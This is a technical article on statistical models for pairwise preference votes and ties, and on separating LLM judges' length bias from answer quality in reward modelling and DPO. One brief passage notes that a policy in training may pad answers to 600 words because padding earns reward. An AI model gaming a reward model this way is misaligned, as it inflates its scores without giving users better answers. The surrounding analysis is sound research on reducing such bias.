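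Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, covers the general case of a linear formula added to a deep network. The linear part is unidentifiable if some of it can be moved to the network without changing the loss. The usual remedy is orthogonalisation, which removes from the network's output everything that a linear function of the chosen features could reproduce, leaving that part to the linear formula. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear part unique. In a toy example in *deepregression* (2021), with 1,000 data points and a true slope of 2, the network takes the same variable as input as the linear term, and orthogonalisation allows the linear term to recover the slope.

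The toy example works because the variable has only one effect, and the linear term should receive all of it. In preference data, length affects judges and also correlates with quality. Orthogonalisation would assign both to c, at least as far as a straight line can capture them. This is the convention of Fan and colleagues in another form. Rügamer's own method shows that the assignment is arbitrary, because it trains the network without any constraint and then moves the linear part into the linear term without changing any prediction.

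Using a network too simple to represent length would make the coefficient c identifiable, but c would still not measure bias, because it would depend on what the network leaves out. For example, if r could detect only factual errors and politeness, c would include the value of every other merit that tends to come with length.

### Thurstone's covariances

Thurstone's model has a further set of parameters that win rates fail to determine. In its general form the impressions made by different items may vary by different amounts and may be correlated. Two jokey answers, for example, will both please a judge who likes jokes and both annoy one who doesn't. With mean impressions μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab,

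P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2σ_ab))

Thurstone's Case V assumes equal variances and zero correlations, while Case III keeps the zero correlations but lets the variances differ. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, shows that each case is equivalent to models with other covariance structures, and sorts the structures into equivalence classes. This ambiguity arises partly because a judge's good mood can raise the impression of every item by the same amount, which increases all the covariances but changes no choices. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, extends the analysis to experiments in which each judge compares many pairs.

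In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) remove this ambiguity and the arbitrary choice of units by convention. They show that pairwise win rates still do not determine the means and covariances for three or more items, because infinitely many combinations give the same win rates. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are. Asking judges to pick the best of three items does determine both the means and the covariances, under the same conventions.

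Suppose A, B and C have equal means, and B and C are near-copies that every judge rates almost alike. Judges still split evenly on each pair. When offered all three, half the judges choose A and the other half divide evenly between B and C, so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Three unrelated answers with equal means and variances would each get a third.

Best-of-three choices could therefore show that judges differ in their taste for length, because impressions of long answers would rise and fall together from judge to judge. The average taste would remain unidentified, because the mean impression of an answer is θ + cx, which stays the same if we add δx to each answer's quality θ and subtract δ from c. This holds however many answers the judge sees at once.

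## Do ties help separate quality from nuisance attributes?

Many annotation tools let judges declare a tie between two responses. These ties could help measure length bias, but only if judges declare them when the responses are equal in quality, not merely when they seem equal. In that case, a tie between a terse answer and one three times as long would suggest that the two are equally good, and votes on such pairs would show the effect of length alone.

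### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that judges overlook small differences. A judge gets a noisy impression of the gap between two answers and names a winner only if that impression exceeds a threshold α. Write d = φ_a − φ_b for the gap in apparent quality, p = e^φ for an item's strength, and ν = e^α. Leaving out presentation order,

P(a beats b) = σ(d − α) = p_a / (p_a + νp_b)

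P(b beats a) = σ(−d − α) = p_b / (p_b + νp_a)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Glenn and David had added a similar threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960.

Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. In the Bradley-Terry model, a's wins over b and b's wins over a stand in the ratio p_a to p_b. Davidson wanted to keep that ratio when judges can also tie, which Rao and Kupper's model does not do. He gave a tie its own weight, ν times the geometric mean of the two strengths:

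P(a beats b) = p_a / D

P(tie) = ν√(p_a p_b) / D

P(b beats a) = p_b / D

where D = p_a + p_b + ν√(p_a p_b). The two models use ν for different quantities, and some papers write Davidson's weight as 2ν, so published values need care.

Suppose a has strength 4 and b has strength 1, a gap of ln 4 = 1.39 logits. With ν = 1, Davidson's weights are 4 for a win, 2 for a tie and 1 for a loss, which add up to 7. The Rao-Kupper column uses ν = 2 so that two equally strong answers tie a third of the time in both models.

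| Outcome | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| a wins | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Tie | 28.6% | 22.2% |
| b wins | 14.3% | 11.1% |

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Few developers use either model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the makers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before training. Chatbot Arena's analysts took the other common shortcut and counted a tie as half a win for each side. Applied to the pair above, whose true gap is 1.39 logits, the shortcuts give these estimates:

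| Treatment of ties | If Davidson's model is true | If Rao and Kupper's is true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Count half a win each | 0.92 | 1.25 |

Counting ties as half-wins underestimates the gap under both models. Dropping ties overestimates it under Rao and Kupper's model, but gives the correct gap under Davidson's, with some loss of precision. Ties become rarer as the gap widens, so the tie rate helps estimate its size. If ν is known, dropping ties discards about 14% of the information about this pair's gap, but it would discard none if the two answers were equal.

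How ties are handled matters little when there are few of them. In the survey of Viennese students, about 11% of the answers expressed no preference. Cattelan fitted the data once with half-wins and once with a threshold. London's score was 0.982 with half-wins and 0.998 with the threshold, and the standard errors were about 5% smaller with the threshold.

The same survey shows a weakness of both tie models. Students split 135 to 140 between Milan and St. Gallen, and 28 had no preference. They split less evenly between Milan and Barcelona, 104 to 132, yet 67 had no preference. A model with a single ν predicts more ties in the first comparison because it was closer.

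Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, met this problem on a larger scale in Chatbot Arena votes. The classic models had errors of more than 10% on tie outcomes. Their remedy gives each pair of systems its own tie parameter, ν_ij = e^η_ij. A free parameter for every pair would risk overfitting, so they build η_ij from a short list of numbers for each system:

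η_ij = g_i · u_j + g_j · u_i

The g's are estimated and the u's are fixed in advance. This cut the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a comparable amount. However, the extra flexibility can make ties less informative about the gap in quality. If every pair had a free tie parameter, that parameter could match any tie rate, and the tie rate would no longer provide evidence about the gap.

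### Why voted ties leave c undetermined

In both classic models, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss depend on the two answers only through their apparent qualities φ. Moving along the flat direction changes θ and c but no φ, so all three probabilities stay the same for any ν. Ties therefore do not identify the effect of an answer's fixed length. Pair-specific tie parameters do not help either, because they add unknowns without changing φ.

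The three answers from the previous section show what goes wrong. A is short, B and C are long, and c is 0.8. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, the tie rates are:

| Pair | Gap in quality | Gap in apparent quality | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 33.1% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 33.2% |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32.6% |

Judges tie A and C most often, although these two are the furthest apart in quality, because C's length makes up for most of its deficit. The true length coefficient is c = 0.8, but an analyst who took the frequent ties to mean that A and C were equally good could explain why A still wins more often than C only by concluding that judges dislike length, with c = −0.2.

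We can calculate the effect of length if we know from another source that two answers are equally good. Suppose the answers have 100 and 300 words, and the longer one wins 60% of the votes that are not ties. Under Davidson's model, the log-odds of those votes equal the gap in apparent quality, which here comes from length alone. If c is the effect of each extra hundred words, then 2c = ln(60/40) = 0.41, so c is about 0.20 logits. We can identify c because we already know the answers are equally good, so we don't need the judges' ties.

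### Separating whether from which way

Ties could identify c without outside knowledge if judges decided whether to call a tie on one basis and chose the winner on another. A model from October 2026 has the right form for this, although its designers built it for a different purpose. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask an LLM judge how two items differ, for example two cover letters. The judge names some features and reports which letter is stronger on each. A feature that goes unmentioned counts as a kind of tie. Let Δ be the first item's score on a feature minus the second's. The model has two stages:

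P(judge mentions the feature) = σ(f(Δ) + γ)

P(first item is stronger, given a mention) = σ(Δ + κ)

The function f is an increasing function of |Δ|, the size of the gap; they use log(2 cosh Δ). The constant γ measures how readily the judge mentions the feature. Davidson's model is the special case with f(Δ) = log(2 cosh(Δ/2)), γ = −ln ν and no position effect. Rao and Kupper's model does not split into two stages like this.

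Position works differently in the two-stage model than in Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model, which multiplies the first item's strength by e^κ and leaves the tie weight unchanged. Ties in their model are therefore most common when the second item's score is higher by κ, which offsets its worse position. In the two-stage model, position affects only which item wins, and ties are most common between items with equal scores. Showing each pair in both orders could distinguish the models, because the two-stage model predicts the same tie rate in each order and Davidson and Beaver's generally does not.

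With the split, the log-likelihood is also no longer concave, so an optimizer may get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The table shows three settings of Δ and κ under Davidson's f with ν = 1. The two sum to 0.6 in every row, so the second stage is the same throughout.

| Δ | κ | Judge expresses a preference | First wins, if so | First wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.39 | 1.99 | 71.4% | 64.6% | 46.1% |
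| 0 | 0.60 | 66.7% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| 1.39 | −0.79 | 71.4% | 64.6% | 46.1% |

The middle row lies exactly halfway between the other two but gives the first item a lower chance of winning than either of them does. A concave function cannot dip like this. The dip appears because a preference is least likely when Δ is zero, and κ can cancel the effect of any change in Δ on the second stage. Davidson's original model has no κ, and its log-likelihood is concave. With the steeper f that Arnaudo and colleagues use, a dip is possible even without κ. They prove that, for a single feature and with every pair compared at least once, a local peak lies close to the true values when there are many items, but they do not prove that it is the only peak.

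An analyst could treat length the way this model treats position and let it affect only the second stage. The tie rate would then depend on θ alone. Raising the quality of long answers and lowering c to compensate would change the tie rates, so the flat direction would disappear. But this assumes that judges who favour long answers ignore that preference when deciding whether to call a tie, and a judge who thinks the longer answer is better has no reason to ignore it. Arnaudo and colleagues do not make this assumption. Both of their stages use the same score gap, so any effect of length on the judge goes into the scores.

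### Training on ties with an outside label

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models and tested both variants on Chinese-to-English translation. A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

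Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the policy's translations worse. Either tie model avoided this drop in quality and kept the policy closer to its starting point. Training only on clear pairs produced strong, arbitrary preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. At the lowest β tested, the reward gaps on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 for that policy, against 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper model and 2.0 with Davidson's.

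The ties in this experiment come from BLEURT, so they can correct a bias only if BLEURT does not have the same bias. In a second experiment, on summaries, Chen and colleagues had no such metric, so they chose as ties the pairs with the smallest reward gap under a DPO model trained on the same preferences. Those pairs are tied in apparent quality, and training on them would not remove a bias toward length.

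*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) uses ties specifically to remove nuisance attributes. It assumes that changing an irrelevant feature alone would not change a judge's preference, which means c is zero. A policy may still learn to favour length, because the chosen answers are longer on average or because length correlates with merit. More data of the same kind does not help, and the policy fails when the correlation changes after training.

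Their theorem states that this happens "generically". The exception is when votes follow a Bradley-Terry model in the relevant features and the policy can represent those features exactly. The two contributions then cancel, and the best-fitting weight on length is zero. Length gets a nonzero weight when it helps predict votes beyond what the policy captures from the content.

The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of answers that are equal in quality but differ in the irrelevant features, and picks the "winner" of each pair by coin toss. The loss function stays the same. If the policy scores both answers equally, the loss on such a pair is 0.69. If the scores differ by one point, the loss is 0.31 or 1.31 depending on the coin, an average of 0.81, so training pushes the gap towards zero. The judges don't label these pairs, so the method would also work against a real bias of theirs.

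The ordinary comparisons still pull the other way, so the weight on irrelevant features shrinks but does not vanish. For small reward gaps, and with irrelevant features that vary equally in all directions, the fraction that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s²)

Here α is the share of ordinary comparisons, λ is the mean squared difference in each irrelevant feature within ordinary pairs, and s² is the same quantity within ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and s² is five times λ, at most 32% of the weight remains. If s² equals λ, at most 70% remains. Ties therefore work best when the tied answers differ greatly in the irrelevant features.

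Moya and colleagues used invented hotels to test whether ties help. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with or without ties, and measured how often the model picked the better hotel.

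| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% ties, irrelevant details still tracking quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 30% ties, irrelevant details at opposite extremes | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate series of runs, making ties just 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

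These results are strong, but the experimenters wrote the formula for hotel quality, so they knew which hotels were tied. There is no such formula for chatbot answers. A reply under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the paper, acknowledges this limit. If the best available measure of quality is a careful but imperfect rating, ties based on it reduce reliance on shallower cues but cannot correct the rating's own errors.

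Instead of labeling ties by coin toss, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels them all in one direction, picked to cancel the average stylistic difference between chosen and rejected answers. Random labels only dampen the effect of that difference, which remains in the ordinary pairs. Labeling in one direction can cancel it, but introduces a new bias if the assumptions about style are wrong. Cancelling the average also doesn't remove the correlation between style and accuracy.

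A tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent between the two answers, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, select the ties with the largest reward gaps. With 500 ties in a similar hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% with selected ties and 74.6% with random ones. In a second task, the better answer was always the safe one and the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis. The corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

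In both tasks, the researchers made each tie by altering only irrelevant features of one answer, so the two answers were equal in quality. On natural data, a large reward gap between two answers labeled as tied may mean that the policy has learned a bias, or that one answer is better and the label is wrong. The same rule of selecting the pairs with the largest gaps would collect both kinds, and training on the second kind would teach the policy to ignore a real difference in quality.

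## How are the models fitted, and what goes wrong?

Analysts usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed votes most probable. In a logistic regression, the model's predicted totals match the observed totals at these values. Each answer's predicted probabilities of winning add up to the number of comparisons it won. The predicted number of wins for first-shown answers equals the observed number, which sets κ. The predicted value of the winners' total length minus the losers' total length also equals the observed value, which sets c.

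When every answer has a fixed length, the win totals already determine the winners' total excess length, so the condition for c is redundant. This leaves one equation too few to determine the parameters, which is equivalent to the flat direction described earlier.

Without ties, the log-likelihood is concave, so any method that keeps climbing will reach the top if there is one. Butler and Whelan describe a simple method that Ford published in 1957, which repeatedly updates each item's strength p = e^θ:

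new p_i = (wins of i) / Σ_j [n_ij / (p_i + p_j)]

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons and both strengths start at 1. The first update gives 3/2 = 1.5 for A and 1/2 = 0.5 for B. Their ratio is 3, which matches A's record, and further updates change nothing. For models with covariates, Yan recommends standard logistic regression software when there are a moderate number of items. With more items, he alternates between updating the qualities in Ford's way and updating the coefficients by Newton's method.

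### When no finite estimate exists

Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum. Suppose answers A and B have beaten each other once, C and D have done the same, and A has beaten C in the only comparison between the two pairs. Raising the scores of A and B together by another logit makes A's win over C more probable without changing the probability of the other results, so no finite gap between the pairs maximizes the likelihood. The model still rates A and B as equal, but the fitted probability that either beats C or D is 1.

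Ford proved that finite estimates exist in the plain model unless the items can be divided into two groups with no win for the second group over the first. This can be checked by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Finite estimates exist if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from every item to every other. Software may not report a failure clearly. Butler and Whelan remark that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates do not exist.

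The problem is an instance of separation, which occurs when some combination of the parameters favours the actual winner in at least one comparison and never favours the loser. Adding a covariate makes separation more likely because it gives the model another way to predict every result. Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders and always picks the first answer. Every answer has then beaten every other one, so the graph is strongly connected and the plain model rates them all as equal. With a position term in the model, the likelihood keeps rising as κ grows, and in the limit any finite qualities fit perfectly, because the judge's votes contain no information about quality.

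Strong connection is therefore still necessary when the model has covariates, but it is not sufficient. Yan's general condition is that the observed totals must lie strictly inside the convex hull of all possible totals. The judge's results in the example don't meet this condition because first-shown answers won the maximum possible number of times. Similarly, c has no finite estimate on a leaderboard where the longer reply wins every vote.

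### Penalties and adaptive pairing

The usual remedy is a penalty, which pulls extreme estimates inwards. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, compared four penalties for use in educational assessment, where examiners judge essays two at a time. Each one adds an adjustment a_i to an essay's number of wins before the fitting:

- The ε-adjustment uses a_i = ε(1 − 2 × share of comparisons won). With the common setting ε = 0.3, an essay that won all 20 of its comparisons counts as having won 19.7.
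- The α-adjustment uses a_i = α(1 − 2 × average fitted chance of beating each other essay). This is equivalent to giving every pair of essays a small fraction of an extra win each way.
- The dummy-item method adds an imaginary essay of average quality. Every real essay beats it and loses to it a quarter of a time.
- Firth's method adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood, which removes the largest term in the bias of the estimates.

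All four worked well in simulations with random pairing. But to save effort, some assessments pair essays adaptively, matching each with others that seem about equally good. Hamilton and Tawn simulated this with a Swiss system, which pairs items with similar numbers of wins so far. Only the α-adjustment then gave roughly the right spread of qualities, and the others exaggerated it.

They found the same problem in real data on 150 English essays. Examiners had judged the essays once with adaptive pairing and once with random pairing, at about 14 comparisons per essay each time. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated qualities, in logits. The last column uses all available comparisons, about 31 per essay.

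| Penalty | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With the ε-adjustment, which appears to be the most common penalty in this field, the spread was more than twice as large in the adaptive data as in the combined data. Adaptive pairing exaggerates the spread because it often matches two strong essays. One of them has to win, and with few comparisons the model overestimates the winner because it beat a strong opponent. The likelihood has the same formula under either kind of pairing, so the fit does not reveal the exaggeration.

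The ε-adjustment fails to correct this because it depends on the share of wins. Suppose an essay would beat the others 95% of the time on average. With random pairing, it wins about 19 of 20 comparisons, and the adjustment is 0.3 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.27 wins. With adaptive pairing, it is compared with essays of similar quality and wins about 10 of 20, so the adjustment is about zero. The α-adjustment uses the essay's fitted chances of beating each of the other essays, including those it was never compared with, so it stays near −0.27.

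No single α suits every schedule, since 0.5 worked best on the adaptive essay data but shrank the estimates too much on the random data. Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose a bootstrap correction. The analyst fits the model, uses the fitted qualities to simulate new assessments with the same pairing rule, and refits the model to each one. The analyst then subtracts the average error in the simulations from the original estimates. This removed nearly all the bias in their simulations, but it requires knowing the pairing rule, and they could not apply it to the essays because its details were unavailable. Anyone who chooses the next pair of chatbot answers based on earlier votes faces the same difficulty.

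These penalties generally cannot determine c for attributes that are fixed for each answer. The ε- and α-adjustments depend on the votes and the fitted probabilities, which stay the same along the flat direction. Firth's method fails because the determinant is zero. The dummy item is an exception if the imaginary comparisons leave out length. The penalty then depends on θ alone and determines c, but only by assumption, as a prior would.

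### What a prior does along the flat direction

Xu and colleagues give each θ a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, and c a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². The most probable value of c is then

ĉ = λN · Cov(φ, x) / (λN · Var(x) + τ⁻²)

where N is the number of answers. To see why, suppose there are so many votes that the apparent qualities φ are known exactly. Every split θ = φ − cx fits the votes equally well, so only the priors matter. They favour the c that minimises

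λ · Σ(θ_i − average θ)² + c²/τ²

This amounts to regressing apparent quality on length and shrinking the coefficient towards zero. The formula treats any part of apparent quality that varies with length as bias, and τ controls the amount of shrinkage.

In the earlier example with one short answer and two long ones, φ was 1.0, 1.3 and 0.8, and the true c was 0.8. With Xu and colleagues' usual values, λ = 1 and τ⁻² = 0.1, the formula gives ĉ = 0.04. Ten copies of each answer would raise ĉ only to 0.05, the value from Fan and colleagues' rule.

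A smaller τ shrinks ĉ but provides no evidence that the judge is unbiased. For 30 answers, half of them long, the usual setting keeps 99% of the regression slope, whereas τ = 0.1 keeps 7%. Estimating τ from the data gave Xu and colleagues no consistent improvement. Their procedure sets τ² from the average of ĉ² and κ̂², plus their uncertainties, so a strong position effect also loosens the prior on length. But a judge who favours the first answer is not obviously more likely to favour long ones.

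### Random effects and regression on length

The leftover terms in BradleyTerry2 are random effects. Reading them as quality puts the same normal prior on θ, with λ equal to one over their variance. If the analyst puts no prior on c, τ is infinite and the formula becomes

ĉ = Cov(φ, x) / Var(x)

which is the ordinary regression slope, as in Fan and colleagues' rule. Applying that rule by regressing plain Bradley-Terry scores on length and keeping the residuals is called residualisation. With limited data, random effects and residualisation can differ slightly, since the random-effects model also shrinks the qualities and gives less weight to answers with few comparisons. But both assume that quality and length are uncorrelated. On five LLM judges with a taste for elaborate answers, Xu and colleagues found no difference in average accuracy between residualisation and their joint model.

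The correction can make rankings less accurate even when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues simulated a judge with no biases and measured top-k recall, the share of the k best answers that a method puts in its own top k. The plain model scored 0.86 and the model with bias terms 0.79. In a small sample, quality and length are correlated by chance, and the correction removes that correlation. With 30 answers, half of them long, and the simulation's standard deviation of 1.25 logits in quality, chance alone typically makes the mean quality of long and short answers differ by nearly half a logit.

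In further simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and eventually it did more harm than good. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the number of answers and the true size of the bias, c. An uncorrected score is wrong by c for each unit of length, while a fully corrected score is wrong by the slope of true quality on length, so the correction can help more when c is large. In the three-answer example, the two errors are 0.8 and 0.75, so correcting achieves almost nothing.

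### Many items and an unknown link

If the covariate varies between comparisons, as length does on a leaderboard, c has a unique estimate without such an assumption. As items are added, this estimate also gains precision faster than the estimates of the qualities. With n items and one comparison per pair, the estimate of each quality depends mainly on the n − 1 comparisons involving that item, while all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons help to estimate c. In Yan's simulations with 100 items, the 95% confidence intervals were about 1.14 logits wide for a quality and 0.12 for a coefficient. With 200 items, the widths were 0.81 and 0.06.

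As a side effect of this difference in precision, errors in the many quality estimates shift the estimate of c. The shift shrinks no faster than the standard error of that estimate, so adding items does not make it negligible by comparison. Econometricians call this the incidental parameter problem. Yan derives a formula for the shift and subtracts it. In his simulations, the correction made little practical difference. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true coefficient about 94% of the time without it and about 95% with it.

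All of this assumes that the logistic curve is correct. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, avoid that assumption with the help of a "special regressor", a continuous covariate X that varies from one comparison to the next. They set its coefficient to 1 and replace each vote with

Y = (a − 1[X > 0]) / f(X)

where a is 1 if the first item wins and 0 otherwise, 1[X > 0] is 1 when X favours the first item, and f is the density of X given the other covariates.

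Suppose there is no noise and the first item is better by 0.5. It then wins whenever X is above −0.5. The numerator is 1 when X is between −0.5 and 0, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the density makes every part of the range of X count equally, so Y averages 0.5, the width of that interval. In general, Y averages the quality gap plus the effect of the other covariates, so ordinary least squares can estimate both.

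The method requires X to vary widely enough to outweigh any difference in quality plus noise. If X were the difference in length, a sufficiently long reply from the weakest chatbot would have to beat one from the strongest. The method would also fix the coefficient of length at 1 instead of estimating it, so quality would be measured in units of length. Attributes that are fixed for each item remain unidentifiable.

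Song and colleagues compared their estimator with a logistic fit in simulations with 100 items. They report errors for three of the items, and the table shows the average error for the one with the largest errors.

| True noise | Logistic fit | Semiparametric |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Logistic, smaller spread | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Mixture of two normals | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Standard logistic | 0.01 | −0.07 |

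The logistic fit does badly in the first three rows, but the second row suggests that the shape of the curve is not the main cause. In that row the noise is logistic, and only its spread differs from the spread in the model. An ordinary logistic regression would adjust for this by rescaling all its coefficients, but this one could not because the comparison also fixed the coefficient of X at 1 in the logistic model.

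The logistic estimates of the other covariates' coefficients were almost exactly right in every case. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because so many comparisons contribute to them. The simulation's design could also explain it. They built X partly from the other two covariates, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and gave those covariates true coefficients of −0.5 and 0.5. The covariates therefore have no net effect on who wins, and a logistic model can get their coefficients right even with the wrong spread. The result is weak evidence that estimates of c are generally accurate when the link is wrong.

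### What a standard error covers

A standard error on c describes how much the estimate would vary if judges voted again, assuming the model is right. It does not account for the possibility that longer replies win because their content is better.

Intervals that depend on a prior can be more misleading still. With a fixed length for each answer and unlimited votes, the posterior standard deviation of c in Xu and colleagues' model is

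1 / √(λN · Var(x) + τ⁻²)

At their usual settings, with half the answers long, this is 0.36 for 30 answers and 0.04 for 3,000. The votes contain no information about c in either case. The interval narrows because the model assumes that quality is unrelated to length and applies that assumption to more answers. If the assumption is false, the interval narrows around the wrong value.

The standard errors of the estimated qualities also depend on which item the analyst sets to zero. In Cattelan's analysis of the Vienna survey, St. Gallen's estimated quality is 0.085 higher than Milan's, and with Stockholm set to zero their standard errors are 0.043 and 0.044. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a standard error of 0.062 for the difference, but the correct figure is 0.043 because both estimates share the uncertainty about Stockholm. Cattelan recommends reporting quasi-standard errors,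 which are adjusted so that readers can combine them for any pair as if the estimates were independent.

That analysis still treats about 4,450 answers as independent, although they came from only 303 students. Votes by the same judge tend to reflect that judge's tastes. Suppose 20 judges cast 500 votes each, the length differences have a standard deviation of one unit, and most comparisons are close. Treating all 10,000 votes as independent gives a standard error on c of about 0.02. If the judges' own values of c vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the choice of judges adds an error of 0.2/√20 = 0.045, bringing the total to about 0.05. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same judges would reduce the standard error calculated under independence to 0.006, but the true standard error would still be near 0.045.

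Cattelan reviews models that account for correlation between votes by the same judge by giving each judge a random deviation for each item. These models are harder to fit, and a simpler option is to resample whole judges, with all their votes, and see how much the estimate changes.

For an LLM judge, the independent unit may be the set of answers. Xu and colleagues ran their methods several times on each set with different random seeds, but every run used the same stored verdicts. They warn against counting ten sets with six runs each as 60 independent results, so they average the runs within each set before testing. With five sets, the exact test they use cannot give a p-value below 0.06, however large the effect. Asking a deterministic judge the same questions again would not help, because it would return the same verdicts.

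## What extra information separates length from quality?

Votes can't show whether length is part of quality, because that depends on what the score is for. When judges tend to pick the longer of two answers, the extra words may tell the reader something useful or only make the answer look thorough. If the words are useful, length is a mediator, a step in a causal chain in which writing more adds content and the content wins votes; otherwise, it is just presentation. Many long answers win for both reasons, so a developer has to decide which should count before collecting data to separate them.

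### Total effect and effect with content held fixed

In the earlier leaderboard example, a hundred extra words added 0.3 logits in total, 0.1 from the length itself and 0.2 from the content that came with it. *Text-Transport* (2023), a paper on how features of a text affect its readers, calls the total effect the natural effect and the effect with content held fixed the isolated effect. It concentrates on natural effects because features rarely occur alone. Optimism, for example, nearly always comes with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what optimism would mean without it.

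The isolated effect of length matters more for a reward model, because a policy in training will learn to use 600 words for what fits in 100 if padding alone earns reward. People seldom write that way.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat length as an undesirable mediator and ask what a judge would prefer if two outputs were equally long. The answer depends on what the longer output would lose, since cutting 200 words of padding would leave its content intact but cutting 200 words of evidence would make it worse.

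There is evidence that much of the effect of length comes from content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. When they pasted an ordinary answer three times, which adds words but no information, it won less than half the time. But triple repetition is easy to spot, and subtler padding does work. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler, but whenever two answers had the same content, it chose the one with empty, authoritative-sounding clauses.

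In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five LLM judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded one answer to nearly three times its length without adding facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer to the cut one, but three also preferred the expanded answer to the original. A single bias coefficient would subtract the same amount per word from the longer answer's score in both kinds of pairs, although the longer answer was better only in the second.

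People who build length corrections are unsure how much of the length effect to remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since users sometimes ask for longer answers.

### Matching or assigning lengths

An evaluator can avoid having to separate length from quality by making the answers equally long. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers then had the models revise each summary until it was close to a tenth of its article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13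 or 14 words to about one.

Matching shows which system writes better at the imposed length. It does not measure c or show whether the longer drafts deserved to win. Zarei and colleagues measured how consistent the judges were, but not whether people agreed with them.

A researcher can instead measure the total effect of length by assigning it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) told models to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared the answers by target rather than actual length. An initial adjustment for actual length had over-corrected. The training under study had changed how much the model wrote, so holding length fixed removed part of the effect of interest.

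### Paired rendering

Paired rendering measures the effect of length with content held fixed. The evaluator writes the same content in two forms, terse (x = 0) and verbose (x = 1), and the model gives both forms one quality parameter θ. When a judge compares the two forms with the verbose one first,

logit P(verbose beats terse) = θ − θ + c(1 − 0) + κ = c + κ

The logit is c − κ when the terse form comes first. Suppose the verbose form wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The logits are 1.1 and 0.5, so c is half their sum, 0.8, and κ is half their difference, 0.3.

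The flat direction disappears because the verbose and terse forms share a quality parameter. Moving along that direction would raise the verbose form's quality by δ and leave the terse form's quality unchanged, which is impossible unless δ is zero.

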